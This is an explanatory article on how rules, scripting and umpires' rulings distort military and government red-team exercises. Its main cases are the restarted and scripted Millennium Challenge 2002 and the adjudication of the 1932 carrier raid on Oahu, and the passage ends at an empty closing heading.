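# Constrained military and government red-team exercises and their misleading results

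## Exercises, red teams and the people who set the rules

Red teaming tests a defence, a plan or an organisation by having people play its attacker. Armed forces do it in war games, fought on a map or a computer, and in field exercises with real troops. Governments also stage mock attacks on guarded sites, break into their own computer networks and send undercover testers through airport checkpoints. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017) traces modern war gaming to Prussia in the 1820s, where two officers, von Reiswitz and his son, wrote the rules of a *Kriegsspiel* ("war game") and the chief of the general staff introduced it to the army.

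No test of this sort fully reproduces a real attack. Somebody has to decide what the attackers may do, when they must stop and what counts as success. Those decisions can settle the result, so a defence can pass the test and still fall to a real enemy. The best-known example is Millennium Challenge 2002, a $250 million American exercise that the security analyst Micah Zenko (2015) describes in *Millennium Challenge*. After the mock enemy sank warships, the controllers refloated them and continued the exercise.

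### Attackers, defenders and referees

The red team plays the attacker. *Red Team Blue Team Approach*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines it as a group authorised to imitate what a potential adversary could do, in order to improve the defence by demonstrating the effects of a successful attack and what works against it. When a red team plays a whole enemy force, with its own commander and war aims, soldiers call it the opposing force, or OPFOR. Some institutions use "red team" more loosely. *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (2003), a study by the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Secretary of Defense, also covers devil's advocates and outside critics who do not play an enemy.

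Facing the red team is the blue team: the defenders, or the side whose plans are under test.

The control group, which Americans usually call the white cell or white team, stands between the two sides. The University at Albany's *Glossary of Common Red Teaming Terms* (2019) calls its members "coordinators or facilitators". NIST's *White Team* describes their powers more fully. They referee, enforce the rules, score both sides and make sure that the exercise does not disrupt the defenders' real work. They also help to write the rules and choose the measures of success beforehand, and afterwards they normally draw the lessons and publish the results.

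The control group in turn works for whoever commissions the game. In British practice this is the sponsor, a senior officer or official who also defines the problem. A game director is responsible for delivering what the sponsor asked for, and a game controller steers play minute by minute. Sponsors often have a stake in the answer. The UK Ministry of Defence tells of the head of FMC, an American maker of armoured vehicles, who commissioned a business war game on a merger his company had been discussing for more than two years. When the game favoured a different partner, he repeatedly told his team to think again, and they replayed it with changed assumptions. The answer stayed the same, and he eventually accepted it. Another sponsor might have stopped as soon as a replay gave the result he wanted.

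### One exercise from plan to report

Suppose an air force wants to know whether a missile battery can protect one of its bases. Ten aircraft play the enemy. Real pilots fly them and real crews track them on radar, but nobody fires a missile. The base survives if no more than two aircraft get through.

Planners first set the rules of engagement, which limit what the red team may attack, when and by what means. NIST (2008) describes them as detailed guidelines and constraints established before a security test starts. In this exercise, the planners forbid the red team to jam the battery's radar, because airliners use the same airspace, and to fly very low at night, because doing so can kill pilots. Both rules are reasonable, but each removes a method that a real enemy would probably try.

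The planners must also decide what to tell the missile crews. If the crews know that the raid comes on Tuesday night, their commander can put the best operators on shift and have every launcher repaired by Monday. In a no-notice test, the controllers don't tell the defenders when or how the attack will come. NIST's *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* recommends this kind of secrecy for observing everyday security, since staff who don't expect a test won't be especially alert. In a covert test, the tester also poses as an ordinary person, such as a passenger with a bag or a customer placing an order, and the guard may never learn that a test took place. Computer specialists use "covert" more broadly. In NIST's *Covert Testing*, it means any test that senior managers have approved and the technical staff do not know about, so it covers no-notice tests with or without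 a disguise.

In free play, both sides choose their own moves and either can win. *Warfighting*, the US Marine Corps' basic statement of doctrine, says that "only in opposed, free-play exercises can we practice the art of war". Suppose the red commander notices that a hangar blocks the radar's view to the east, and sends two aircraft in behind it to destroy the radar before the main raid. Under free play, the controllers let the move stand, and the battery has to fight without its radar. Under a script, they may tell the red commander to come in from the north at midnight, as the timetable requires, and the gap behind the hangar stays undiscovered. Such scripts are common in training. A contributor to Small Wars Journal complained that the opposing force in most exercises is a role player, often told to behave so that the unit in training can reach its objective. Advice published by the Marine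 Corps Association describes units that must follow a set scenario as doing live-action role play, and recommends giving each side a mission and letting the fight run to its end.

Since no missiles are actually fired, someone has to decide what each shot would have done, which is called adjudication. Umpires may rely on their professional judgement, apply fixed rules and data, or apply the rules and then overrule them when the outcome looks wrong. In some games the players and umpires agree on what happened. Many systems add chance. An online glossary, *Wargame Related Acronyms and Terms*, gives the example of ten aircraft that each have a 50% chance of being shot down. A random number decides each shot, and the most frequent outcome is five losses.

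Applying the same figures to the air base shows how much the umpires' data matter. The battery must bring down at least eight of the ten aircraft. If the shots are independent and each has a 50% chance of success, that happens in about 5% of runs. If the planners assume a better missile, with a 70% chance, the battery passes in 38% of runs. If they also relax the standard, so that the base survives when three aircraft get through instead of two, it passes in 65%, although the crews and the attackers have done nothing differently.

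If the final report records only that the battery protected the base, a general reading it a year later cannot know about the jamming ban, the announced date or the assumed 70%. The general also cannot tell how much of the result was luck, because the exercise ran once. The UK Ministry of Defence cautions against drawing lessons from a single run of a war game, which can show that an outcome is plausible but not that it is probable. Repeated games with different players and starting conditions support firmer conclusions, but field exercises with real aircraft can seldom be repeated many times.

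### Four purposes that need different rules

Whether a rule is good depends on what the exercise is for. People run these exercises to train staff, try out a new concept, measure how well a defence performs, or find its weaknesses, and they often announce several aims at once.

A training exercise succeeds if the missile crews are better at their work afterwards. The red team should press them hard enough to teach them something, but not so hard that the exercise ends in the first hour. Under the US Department of Defense's rules in *DoD Cyber Red Teams* (2024), a red team that plays the enemy in an exercise works closely with the control group and sets its pace to suit the people in training.

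A trial of a new concept is meant instead to produce knowledge about an idea, such as a way of fighting or a weapon that does not yet exist. The blue team may reasonably have imaginary equipment, because the purpose is to find out what such equipment would be worth. The trial must still be able to show that the idea does not work, and organisers who cannot accept that result are running a demonstration. As the Defense Science Board wrote, concepts can fail but "experiments fail only if nothing is learned".

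Measurement estimates how often, or how well, the defence would hold against a specified attacker on an ordinary day. It needs ordinary conditions, a fixed standard and preferably many trials. The Pentagon's instruction therefore has a separate role for red teams that assess networks in daily use, and only a few "trusted agents" know what these teams are doing.

A search for weaknesses needs almost the reverse. The aim is to find as many flaws as possible before an enemy does, so it helps to give the testers the plans and let them question the engineers. The US Navy has run a red team since the early 1970s to look for ways in which an enemy might find or attack its missile submarines, and the Defense Science Board considered access to the details of the submarine programme vital to that team's work. NIST makes a similar distinction for computer networks. An open test, in which the technical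 staff are informed and cooperate, allows a comprehensive examination at lower cost. In a secret test, the testers usually get in through the most elementary flaw available and leave most of the others unexamined. A secret test can show whether the staff would notice an intruder, but an open one reveals little about this because they know it is happening.

The UK Ministry of Defence accepts that a game designed for training may also yield useful analysis. But it repeats the advice Francis McHugh of the US Naval War College gave in 1966, that the main objective should be either to give commanders experience of making decisions or to give them information for decisions. The need to choose becomes clear when an attack succeeds early.

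In the hangar example, the two aircraft behind the hangar destroy the radar ten minutes into a three-day exercise with several hundred people in the field. If the purpose is training, the controllers should tell everyone what happened, restore the radar and carry on; otherwise the crews go home having practised almost nothing. If the purpose is measurement, the result is that the battery lasted ten minutes. Everything afterwards measures only how the battery performs if its radar survives an attack that in fact destroyed it. The restart does harm only when the final report counts three days of successful defence without mentioning that the radar was destroyed after ten minutes.

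A milder form of the same problem arises when umpires soften extreme results to keep the game on course, which British war gamers call moderation. Moderation helps an instructor who wants the class to reach a particular lesson, but the UK Ministry of Defence warns that it can also suppress important findings about how badly a plan would suffer from chance and bad luck.

### Why every test has limits

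Most constraints, meaning the rules and conditions that make a tested attack differ from a real one, exist for legitimate reasons, most obviously safety. Nobody will let a red team shoot at parachutists or cut the power to a hospital to see how the staff would cope.

The law also constrains red teams, particularly on computer networks, where testing without permission is a crime. American military red teams need authorisation for each specific event from the official responsible for each network. They must also report their activity so that commanders can tell it apart from a real intrusion, which limits how secret any test can be.

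Exercises are also limited to avoid disrupting the work that the defence exists to protect. Testing a live system may crash it, so organisations tend to exclude the techniques most likely to do so, though NIST notes that attackers don't hold back in this way. A common compromise is to stop the red team once it has reached a certain level of access, or once the next step would cause damage. This prevents the harm and still shows that it was possible, as long as everyone accepts that the last step would have worked. Defenders who dislike the result can always argue that the attacker would have failed at that step.

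The remaining limits come from budgets and the availability of people. Testers have to finish by a date set by a contract or calendar, whereas a real intruder can take as long as the job requires. Avoiding detection makes the shortage of time worse because the team has to work more slowly. In large exercises, troops and ships are released from other duties for a fixed period, and controllers who have waited months for a parachute battalion are reluctant to send it home early because the opposing force won quickly.

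A constraint affects the result just as much when there is a good reason for it. Leaving out the jamming keeps the airliners safer, but it also means the missile battery has never faced a jammer.

The distortions take five main forms. Controllers restart the game after a successful attack or script its ending, so they choose the outcome. Adjudicators credit the defence with hits it would not have scored or spare it damage it would have suffered. The rules give the red team less time, weaker tools or fewer permitted targets than a real enemy would have. Easy test items, such as a mock bomb that looks the way a screener expects, raise the detection rate without improving the screening. Advance warning lets the defenders prepare in ways they could not for a real attack.

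## How Millennium Challenge 2002 was restarted and scripted

The controllers of Millennium Challenge 2002 restarted the game after a successful enemy attack, and within days they began to script it. They had good reason to restart, since paratroopers, marines and transport aircraft were waiting for their turn and the armed forces soon needed them elsewhere. The scripting did far more harm to the result than the restart did. Much of what is known about it comes from Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine lieutenant general who commanded the red team and submitted a secret report on 12 August 2002. In *How the U.S. military lost a $250 million war game in minutes*, the journalist Nate Jones recounts that he requested the report in 2013 and waited eleven years for the Pentagon to release a censored version. The National Security Archive published that version as *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations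 of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002).

### A theory of short wars

US Joint Forces Command in Norfolk, Virginia, ran Millennium Challenge 2002 from 24 July to 15 August on the orders of Congress. In a summary held by the Hoover Institution, the command said the exercise was meant to assess whether a joint task force could carry out "rapid decisive operations" within the decade. The command hoped that a force with better information and faster decisions could win in weeks a war that had previously taken months.

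Two other ideas supported this one. Under "effects-based operations", commanders would choose diplomatic, economic and military actions for their effect on the enemy's behaviour, instead of simply destroying his forces. "Operational net assessment" was a database and a method of analysing the enemy as a system, so that staff could predict the effects of each action. Maj. Gen. Dean Cash, whose directorate developed these ideas, told reporters at a Pentagon briefing, *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002), that the assessment was meant "to allow us to see all, know all".

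A good deal of money and many careers depended on the theory. The U.S. Naval Institute's *World Naval Developments War Game Raises Questions* (2002) explained that spending more on each soldier's equipment under a fixed budget generally means having fewer soldiers, so a success for the new way of war would have strengthened the case for cutting the army.

The command spent two years preparing. Some 13,500 people took part at 17 simulation sites and nine training grounds, and engineers joined 42 computer models into one simulated battlefield. The scenario was set in 2007, in a Gulf state that most players took to be Iran or Iraq, where a rogue general held the south. Van Riper played the general with a team of 90. Lt. Gen. B. B. Bell of the US Army led a blue team of 350.

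### The promise of free play

Van Riper had reason to be wary after Unified Vision 2001, an exercise that the same command had held the year before. He played a landlocked regional power. Zenko writes that at a crucial moment the control group told Van Riper that the blue team had destroyed all 21 of his deeply buried ballistic missiles. The blue commander had never known where they were. The controllers assumed that future American sensors would find them, but a test of the new ideas should have examined that assumption.

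Joint Forces Command then reported to Congress that Unified Vision had corroborated effects-based operations. Van Riper protested, and officials promised him that the next year's event would be "a free play and honest exercise". Gen. William "Buck" Kernan, the head of the command, repeated the promise on 18 July 2002, telling reporters that "this is free play" and that the opposing force could win. Kernan had personally picked Van Riper for being a "devious sort of guy".

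The exercise began with rules that favoured the blue team. The planners skipped seventeen days of the scenario, during which the American fleet and the leading army and air force units reached the Gulf unopposed. Van Riper had wanted to lay mines and fire on the arriving ships from merchant vessels. The control group refused, saying that the blue team could not revise its orders during the gap. It also forbade the red team to start any significant attack between 9 p.m. and 9 a.m., because it lacked the staff to run the simulation around the clock.

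Van Riper's staff had to document every weapon they asked for, and received only what a regional power could plausibly own in 2007. But the blue team had an airborne laser and other systems that the Pentagon did not expect to field until after that year.

The clearest case is the ship-launched interceptors that the blue team used against ballistic missiles. According to Van Riper's report, the blue team fired 117 of them (68 plus 49). The Pentagon had cancelled one version of the missile, and the first 50 of its replacement were due in 2008, a year after the war in the scenario. Even if those 50 had arrived a year early, the blue team would have fired 67 more than would have existed. Van Riper wrote that "absolutely no conclusions" should be drawn from the success of the simulated missile defense.

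### The first strike

The blue team opened with an ultimatum of eight demands, the last of which was surrender. It expired on the morning of 27 July. Van Riper knew his country's leaders could not accept it. The Bush administration had recently announced a doctrine of pre-emptive war, so he expected an attack whatever he did and decided to strike first.

He avoided sending electronic messages about his preparations because the Americans could intercept almost any of them. Couriers carried the most sensitive orders, and control towers signalled to aircraft with lights. On 26 July about two-thirds of the aircraft assigned to the attack flew a rehearsal over land, and the blue team did not react. Early the next day a second group of American amphibious ships passed through the strait.

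The red team then fired missiles from shore launchers, commercial ships and low-flying aircraft at about the same time. The volley overwhelmed Aegis, the radar system American warships use to track and shoot down incoming missiles. Bell said the red team had "sunk my damn navy". Zenko puts the loss at nineteen ships, including the carrier and several cruisers, and Van Riper told him it took "five, maybe ten minutes".

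Missiles seem to have done most of the sinking, though retellings often credit suicide speedboats. The Naval Institute, working from leaks, reported that small boats destroyed all or much of the amphibious force after a code word in the daily call to prayer. But in his own report, Van Riper listed small boats with the fishing fleet, pirates, mini-submarines and captured freighters, and wrote that these "had minimal effects".

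Accounts differ on how many ships the attack sank. An early account in the Guardian gave sixteen, while Zenko and Jones give nineteen. Van Riper's side relied on a retired naval officer with 30 years in surface ships, who had commanded a unit that taught crews damage control. He judged how each missile hit recorded by the simulation would have affected the ship it struck. His list of losses included major warships and amphibious ships. The control group ruled that the attack had destroyed four ships, none of them of either type. According to Van Riper, the controllers had worked backwards from the "minimal ships needed to enable Blue JTF to continue the exercise" (JTF means joint task force).

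### Thirty-six hours for the live troops

Gary Luck, the retired general who led the control group, telephoned Kernan to tell him the fleet had been sunk. Congress had required the exercise to include live forces as well as simulated ones, and the live part centred on a "forcible entry", in which paratroopers and marines would seize enemy territory. Troops were standing by at Fort Bragg in North Carolina, at Fort Irwin in California and on ships off San Diego. The C-17 transport aircraft were available for only 36 hours, as the war in Afghanistan had priority. With the fleet sunk, the landing force had no ships to land from. "I didn't have a lot of choice", Kernan told Zenko, and he ordered the control group to refloat the ships.

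Restoring the fleet was a reasonable way to save the training. Zenko defended the decision to Jones by pointing out that about a fifth of the participating forces were training on real ranges and could not have done so realistically without the fleet. Japanese umpires also reversed carrier losses in the war game before the battle of Midway, but they had less justification.

However, the command could have separated the live training from the simulated war. Kernan told reporters that in a pure simulation "you stop, you re-cock" and repeat the event as many times as needed to get the data. The live landings could have gone ahead as training while the simulated war either continued with the fleet sunk or restarted from an agreed point with both commanders still free to choose their moves. Instead, the controllers tied the simulated war to the timetable of the real aircraft, so the red team's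 next moves had to allow a landing on a fixed day.

Gary Anderson was a member of the red team, and Dave Dilegge served on a separate Pentagon red team supporting the exercise. In *Six Rules for Wargaming* (2015), they recall that the controllers restored the blue force several times, each time removing some of the red team's capabilities, until the blue team could hold its own. Zenko describes only one refloating. The accounts are easier to reconcile if the later restorations were smaller, since Van Riper wrote that the control group's rulings continued to differ from the simulation's results throughout the exercise, including for air and land forces.

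### The takeover of 29 July

The control group first changed the rules for night operations. On 28 July it told the red team that its ships could not move after nine in the evening, though its ground troops could. At 3:40 the next morning it issued another version, under which both sides could move but "Red forces will not initiate combat but Blue may". That message, which Van Riper copied into his report, restricted only Red's attacks, whereas Zenko describes a rule under which neither side could attack at night. Van Riper considered the confusion over the night rules minor for the test as a whole. The ban on starting attacks was more serious, because it covered half of every day.

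Van Riper effectively lost his command on the same day, 29 July, according to Sean Naylor's August 2002 article in the Army Times, excerpted in Fabius Maximus' *Recommended reading* (2008). His chief of staff, a retired colonel named George Utter, was responsible for getting his orders entered in the simulation. Utter was also a full-time employee of Joint Forces Command, where he reported to Brig. Gen. Jim Smith, the exercise director. That morning Van Riper found Utter giving the staff instructions from Smith that differed from his own. Van Riper told the team to follow them, partly to spare Utter from having to choose between two bosses, and stepped down to become an adviser.

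The official reason for weakening the red team's defences was that the blue team had "not set conditions" for its landing. In a real war it would have waited until it had worn the defences down, but the aircraft in the exercise could not wait, so the controllers did it themselves. According to messages reproduced in Van Riper's report, the surviving anti-aircraft batteries were to switch on their radars and "absorb expected BLUE strikes" through the night. The controllers would turn off any that remained in a two-hour period before the landing. A second message that evening described adjusting troop numbers at one of the objectives "in order to set force ratios". The control group also forbade the red team to fire on the marines' V-22 aircraft or on the C-130 transports.

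Kernan complained, fairly, that the timetable forced the blue team to attempt this landing sooner than any sensible commander would have. The controllers compensated by disarming the red team, so the landing was no longer a test of whether the blue team would have got ashore.

People outside the control group could not tell which fights the blue team had won and which it had been given. Lt. Gen. William Hobbins, who led the air and space forces, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that stealth aircraft had "kick[ed] down the door" of the enemy's air defences. His pilots may well have earned part of that success, since some batteries had already been knocked out when the order to switch on went out, but the rest were transmitting on the controllers' instructions.

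The control group never let the red team use chemical weapons, its strongest means of offsetting American power. Three explanations were given, each plausible by itself. On 29 July Van Riper announced that he would release sarin, a nerve agent, if the blue team invaded his mainland the next day. Smith answered that this did not fit the "persona" written for the enemy general. Van Riper replied in his report that the command's own staff had written the persona he was using, and that it clearly included chemical weapons in the event of an invasion. When Utter asked again on 1 August, the control group said the American response would involve material too highly classified for the exercise. Kernan later told reporters that troops would normally wait for the contamination to clear or land somewhere else, but that the timetable and the available training areas allowed neither.

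By August the control group was scripting whole episodes of the war. The blue team planned to assault four disputed islands in the Strait of Hormuz but could not gather enough strength against the defenders. On 5 August the control group directed the red team to script a surrender on two of the islands. Van Riper offered three possible explanations for the blue team's shortfall: the planners had made his forces too large, the blue team's intelligence had failed, or the simulation had left him with more troops than should have survived. The third would mean that the model had favoured the red team. Because the surrender was scripted, nobody could find out which explanation was correct.

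Scripting also led to the death of the enemy general. The blue team was hunting him, and from 1 August the red team entered his position in the simulation so that American sensors could find him, but they did not. From 5 August the controllers wrote his location into the script each day, and on 9 August he died in a special operations raid planned for that purpose.

An earlier raid shows how such scripting could produce apparent evidence for the theory. Bell praised a plan for a small special operations attack on a terrorist group as a sign that operational net assessment worked, and Cash told reporters what appears to be the same story at the September briefing. Van Riper wrote that the control group's special operations staff had given the information behind the plan directly to the blue team, and that it was added to the assessment database only afterwards.

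### Was the first strike realistic?

The command had good reason to set the first strike aside if faulty software had caused it. Kernan described two faults to reporters. The real ships had to stay in narrow training lanes near the coast, and when the simulation picked up their positions, it moved the simulated fleet close to shore too. The navy would normally have stayed over the horizon, far enough away to give its defences time to work. The model of those defences had also begun shooting at simulated airliners and merchant ships, so the controllers had switched part of it off.

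Naval Gazing's *Millennium Challenge 2002* (2018), an essay on a naval history blog, draws on these remarks to argue that Van Riper exploited the artificial start of the exercise and had "no basis at all to claim victory". It also repeats a harsher charge from the naval analyst Stuart Slade, that Van Riper invented forces he did not have and put missiles on boats too small to carry them. The essay acknowledges that its author found three conflicting versions of events and had no way to choose between them.

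Slade's charge has the least support. Anonymous comments on the Fabius Maximus page make the same accusations, but nobody there answered the blogger's request for documentation. The accusations are also hard to reconcile with the paperwork that the red team had to submit for each weapon. Van Riper wrote that technicians had filtered the true positions of American forces out of his workstations, so he could not have read the blue fleet's location from the computer.

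The simulation faults Kernan cited deserve more weight, and one of them can be partly tested. After the strike, the staff discovered that the linked simulations had prevented the blue team's missiles from shooting down air-launched missiles. The naval expert therefore recounted the losses without any hits from air-launched missiles, which favored the blue team because it assumed a real fleet would have stopped them all. The correction saved one ship, the cruiser *Antietam*, leaving eighteen sunk if the original total was nineteen.

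That recount corrects only for the air-launched missiles. Missiles from the shore and from other ships did the rest of the damage, and if the controllers had switched off defences against those as well, the fleet was still too easy a target. The expert also did not correct for the ships' position near the coast. The Naval Institute suggested that if the American ships had been manoeuvring, the red team might have hit one first and given the others time to defend themselves. The nineteen ships are therefore not a sound estimate of what a real attack would have achieved.

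The artificial start helped both sides. The time jump put the fleet within range, but it also spared the fleet the mines and the missiles from merchant ships on its way in. According to Zenko's summary of the command's 752-page final report, the red team caught the blue team off guard largely because the blue team kept to well-known American tactics. Even the Naval Gazing essay concedes that the report does not name the simulation faults as the cause of the defeat.

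The blue staff did not see the attack coming, a part of the defeat that does not depend on the missile models. Their own assessment of 15 July had noted that the enemy's flights over water were consistent with practice for a simultaneous missile attack on an important American ship. Cash said that he could see both sides' plans and knew the strike was on its way, while the staff had "absolutely no idea". The commander had an inkling from talking to other commanders. Cash said of operational net assessment, the tool that was supposed to provide the warning, that "obviously, it failed". Moving the fleet over the horizon would have given it more time to shoot but would not have warned the staff of the attack.

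### The command's defence

Kernan argued mainly that Van Riper had mistaken an experiment with new ideas for an exercise of trained forces, and that the controllers had to make sure each idea was tried. He said Van Riper focused only on his own force and had no interest in the timetable everyone else was following. Kernan regretted using the words "free play" and denied that anyone had decided the result in advance. His deputy, Vice Adm. Martin Mayer, rejected any notion that "the books were cooked", and Gen. Peter Pace, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told reporters that the money "was well spent", as Nextgov's *Intercepts* (2002) reported.

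Zenko is more sympathetic to the command than most writers. He considers the usual story misleading because it comes largely from Van Riper, and he thinks Congress's demands, unclear aims and changing lines of authority made the failures inevitable. Van Riper also wanted a particular result. He thought the new ideas were dangerous, feared that they would soon shape an invasion of Iraq, and set out to show their weakness by winning.

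Those are good reasons to check what Van Riper wrote against other sources, but the command confirmed his central point. According to the final report, as Zenko quotes it, the red team's free play was "eventually constrained to the point where the end state was scripted", and the scripting "ensured a blue team operational victory". The command also conceded that the rule changes might have given the blue team an advantage. In his own report, Van Riper graded each restriction by how much it would distort the assessment, and called several minor.

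An experiment must be able to count against the idea it tests, so Kernan's distinction between an experiment and an exercise does not make the result reliable. Cash said that he wanted his concepts to fail and worked hard to make them fail, but he also told reporters that his own directorate had developed the concepts and designed the experiment. Anderson and Dilegge regard this as the root of the problem, because the people whose ideas were being tested oversaw the red team, the blue team and the control group, and then wrote the analysis. They add that independent analysts had earlier recommended dropping the ideas altogether, and that the command replaced those analysts with its own.

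Officials first emphasised that the exercise had validated every major concept, but by 17 September Kernan was putting forward only two of the four main ones: a standing headquarters staff and a group linking the military with other government agencies. He said effects-based operations and operational net assessment needed more work, although he still expected effects-based operations to become doctrine.

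### Lessons that did not depend on who won

Some of what the command wanted to learn depended little on the fighting. During the exercise Bell planned the landings from the air, in a C-17 fitted with a communications system that had cost about $500,000. He kept in touch with more than 400 planners and commanders, and lost contact for only about 15 minutes while moving from the aircraft to a ship. The controllers had switched off the enemy's missiles, but that did not affect this finding. Kernan had also forced Bell to launch a raid before conditions were right. He said its purpose was to see how quickly the staff could gather intelligence and plan, and that winning was secondary. Van Riper did not dispute such results. He wrote that he had not been able to observe the technical and procedural trials, and that the exercise might have helped to develop some procedures as long as nobody presented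 it as more than training.

The first strike was also useful to those who took it seriously. Bell called the exercise a "watershed" for red teaming and estimates that he set up at least 20 red teams in his later commands. The command as an institution learned less from it. Jones found that in the final report, the command described the loss of the carrier group as "moderately unsuccessful".

The exercise could not show whether rapid decisive operations would defeat an enemy who was free to respond. This mattered in the summer of 2002 because many participants thought the scenario resembled the plans then being drafted for an invasion of Iraq. After the exercise, Donald Rumsfeld, the Secretary of Defense, sent Kernan a note asking what he had learned from it "that we ought to apply to Iraq".

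## Umpires who decide what an attack achieved

The 2002 dispute over how many ships the first strike had sunk was about adjudication. Umpires can check their tables and judgement against past wars when the weapons are familiar, but they have little to check against when the kind of attack is new. For example, when two American aircraft carriers raided Oahu during an exercise in February 1932, no navy had yet launched a carrier raid of that size in war.

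### From a searchlight beam to a casualty list

The undated manual *Regulations, Maneuver Rules, and Umpire Instructions for Joint Army and Navy Exercises* describes how American umpires worked between the wars. It may have been written a few years after the raid. A ship simulated gunfire by shining a searchlight on its target, and shore batteries fired blanks. If a fleet wanted to bombard a fort, the umpire with the fleet told the chief umpires, who told the umpires at the fort. The umpires at the fort reported how the garrison responded, and the chief umpires then ruled on the damage and sent the ruling back down the chain. This procedure suited a bombardment that lasted an afternoon, but aircraft cross an airfield in a minute or two, so umpires probably had to reconstruct much of an air attack after the planes had left.

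The umpires assessed damage using each branch's current rules. The Coast Artillery, the part of the Army that manned the shore guns, supplied the rules for how many aircraft those guns shot down, and the fleet supplied the rules for guns on ships. The two services had to use the same rules only for combat between aircraft. The chief umpires could change any rule, but each branch provided the initial ratings for its own guns. The assumed chance of a hit could decide the result, as it did for the missile battery defending the air base.

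This can happen without dishonesty. Albert Nofi's *To Train the Fleet for War* (2010) examines the Navy's "fleet problems", the large manoeuvres it held between 1923 and 1940. According to The Tides of History's review of the book (2020), cheating was surprisingly rare, and hundreds of officers might spend several days afterwards arguing over what had happened. But the umpires were not outsiders. For the 1932 exercise, the commander of the attacking fleet chose the umpires aboard his own ships. The U.S. Navy's *Grand Joint Exercise No. 4 to be held in Hawaii, 1932* (1931) made the fleet's commander-in-chief the Navy's chief umpire. The commander-in-chief, Admiral Frank Schofield, had issued the fleet's umpire instructions in October 1931.

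Umpires also made rulings to keep an exercise on schedule. Scot MacDonald's *Flattops in the War Games* (1962) describes how enemy battleships caught the carrier *Lexington* at close range in Fleet Problem IX, held off Panama in 1929. In a real battle they would surely have sunk her. The umpires ruled her only damaged and limited her to 18 knots, because losing a carrier so early would have spoiled the "interesting" part still to come. The next morning the chief observer lifted that penalty, and her aircraft attacked her sister ship, the *Saratoga*. Other battleships had already "sunk" the *Saratoga*, but she still went on to launch two more squadrons.

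The umpires gave the *Saratoga*'s raid on the Panama Canal locks full credit, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Fleet Problem IX*. So the Navy came away with a much clearer idea of what carriers could destroy than of how long they would survive near an enemy fleet.

Umpires had even less evidence for judging earlier air attacks on the Panama Canal. In 1923 one aircraft, representing a whole air group, dropped ten miniature bombs on a spillway and theoretically destroyed it. The planners banned such simulated aircraft for 1932, so the umpires judging the raid on Oahu were at least assessing planes that had actually flown there.

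### Sunday, 7 February 1932

Grand Joint Exercise 4 reversed the usual roles by making the Americans the attackers. In the Army-Navy Joint Board's plan, *Grand Joint Exercise Number 4, to Be Held in Hawaii, 1932*, an enemy called Black had captured Oahu and an American force called Blue had to retake it. Blue had all the battleships. Black had coast guns, submarines, minelayers and the Army's aircraft on the island.

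The defenders also knew they were at war. They learned from their orders that the American fleet had left the West Coast on 1 February with about 40,000 troops, most of them imaginary, and would probably attack Oahu. Time's *Grand Joint Exercise No. 4* reported that the defenders expected the main attack at Pearl Harbor and sent patrols to guard the coast against a surprise landing.

Rear Admiral Harry Yarnell, who commanded the attackers' carriers, took the *Saratoga* and the *Lexington* ahead of the main fleet and approached at night without lights. The carriers began launching aircraft at about 5:40 on Sunday morning, some forty miles off the island, in squalls and a 35-knot wind. Yarnell's detailed account of the raid, *Operations of the BLUE Air Force in Grand Joint Exercise No. 4* (1932), gives the total as 150 aircraft, though a table in the same report lists 139 as taking part.

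The attackers mainly targeted the defenders' air force. Fighters bombed and machine-gunned the hangars at Wheeler Field, in the middle of the island, and at Luke Field, on Ford Island inside Pearl Harbor. Scouts attacked bombers that the Army had dispersed to smaller airfields. The *Lexington*'s heavier aircraft bombed Schofield Barracks and its depots. Yarnell described the simulated opposition as "slight". A few of his pilots met Army planes in the air, but most saw none.

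The defenders had still fooled some of the attackers. Several squadrons flew over rows of aircraft at Luke Field, and at least two machine-gunned them before learning that they were dummies. Fifteen bombers dropped forty-five 500-pound bombs on an ammunition depot and claimed sixteen hits, but the Army had already moved the ammunition.

### The umpires' arithmetic

The umpires ruled that by eight the next morning the attackers had lost 26 of the 139 aircraft to enemy action, nearly one in five. They seem to have tried to judge what each group had flown through rather than apply a flat percentage. The scouts lost 12 of 36, the fighters 13 of 72 and the heavy bombers one of 30. One scouting squadron lost seven of its twelve planes, and three of its pilots had attacked an airfield in the line of fire of an anti-aircraft battery. Yarnell still considered the losses to anti-aircraft guns "unduly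 severe".

Rulings on torpedoes were harder to defend or refute. At 7:25 the submarine S-42 signalled that it had fired two torpedoes at the *Saratoga* from 2,500 yards, and the umpire ruled that the carrier had taken 19% damage. An hour later S-42 signalled that it had fired four at the *Lexington* from 1,800 yards, and the umpire ruled that they had done no damage. Torpedoes do miss, so both rulings may have been right. Nofi's reviewer mentions that torpedo hits were particularly hard to judge until the Navy introduced dummy torpedoes.

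The heaviest losses came three days later. On the morning of 10 February Yarnell had about 125 aircraft, including 56 fighters. His aircraft raided again, but the defenders were ready and fought back in the air. The umpire ruled that Yarnell had lost 16 fighters and that a bomb had wrecked the *Saratoga*'s flight deck. That evening the chief umpire cut his force to 52 aircraft, only three of them fighters. Yarnell's report does not explain how the other 37 fighters were lost.

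The army historian Shane Reilly, writing in War Room, a journal of the US Army War College, concludes that the umpires imposed heavy losses on the attackers while playing down the damage ashore. Yarnell thought the same at the time. He wrote that a peacetime exercise demonstrates movement, timing and endurance, but that "damage to targets is not demonstrated". He added that umpires ruled in a hurry on incomplete information, using rules that often worked in "artificial, misleading, or unforeseen ways". He estimated that the first raid would have left Ford Island useless as an air base and seriously damaged Wheeler Field, and that the later ones would have given him undisputed control of the air.

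However, Yarnell was judging his own performance. He reported that American aircraft sank the submarine S-42 on 11 February and again on the 12th. He also assumed that he would still have had both carriers in a real war. The umpires had some reason to doubt this, since submarines had repeatedly come within two miles of the carriers.

The umpires were lenient with him in some respects. They never ruled either carrier sunk. When the bomb wrecked the *Saratoga*'s deck, they assumed its planes had been away and let them land on the *Lexington*.

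A safety rule, separate from the umpires' tables, hurt Yarnell by making his pilots take off much closer to the island than they would have in wartime. Submarines were waiting thirty to forty miles to the northeast, roughly where the carriers had to launch. They might have missed him if he had launched from farther out. The exercise therefore exaggerated at least one of the dangers that the umpires counted against carrier raids.

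The rulings also affected the lessons other people drew. When troops landed on 12 February, three fighters were left to protect them, and the defenders' planes strafed the beaches. Major General Malin Craig, who commanded the landing force, concluded that an invasion needs control of the air first. He was right, but the umpires' rulings had largely created his shortage of fighters.

### What the services concluded

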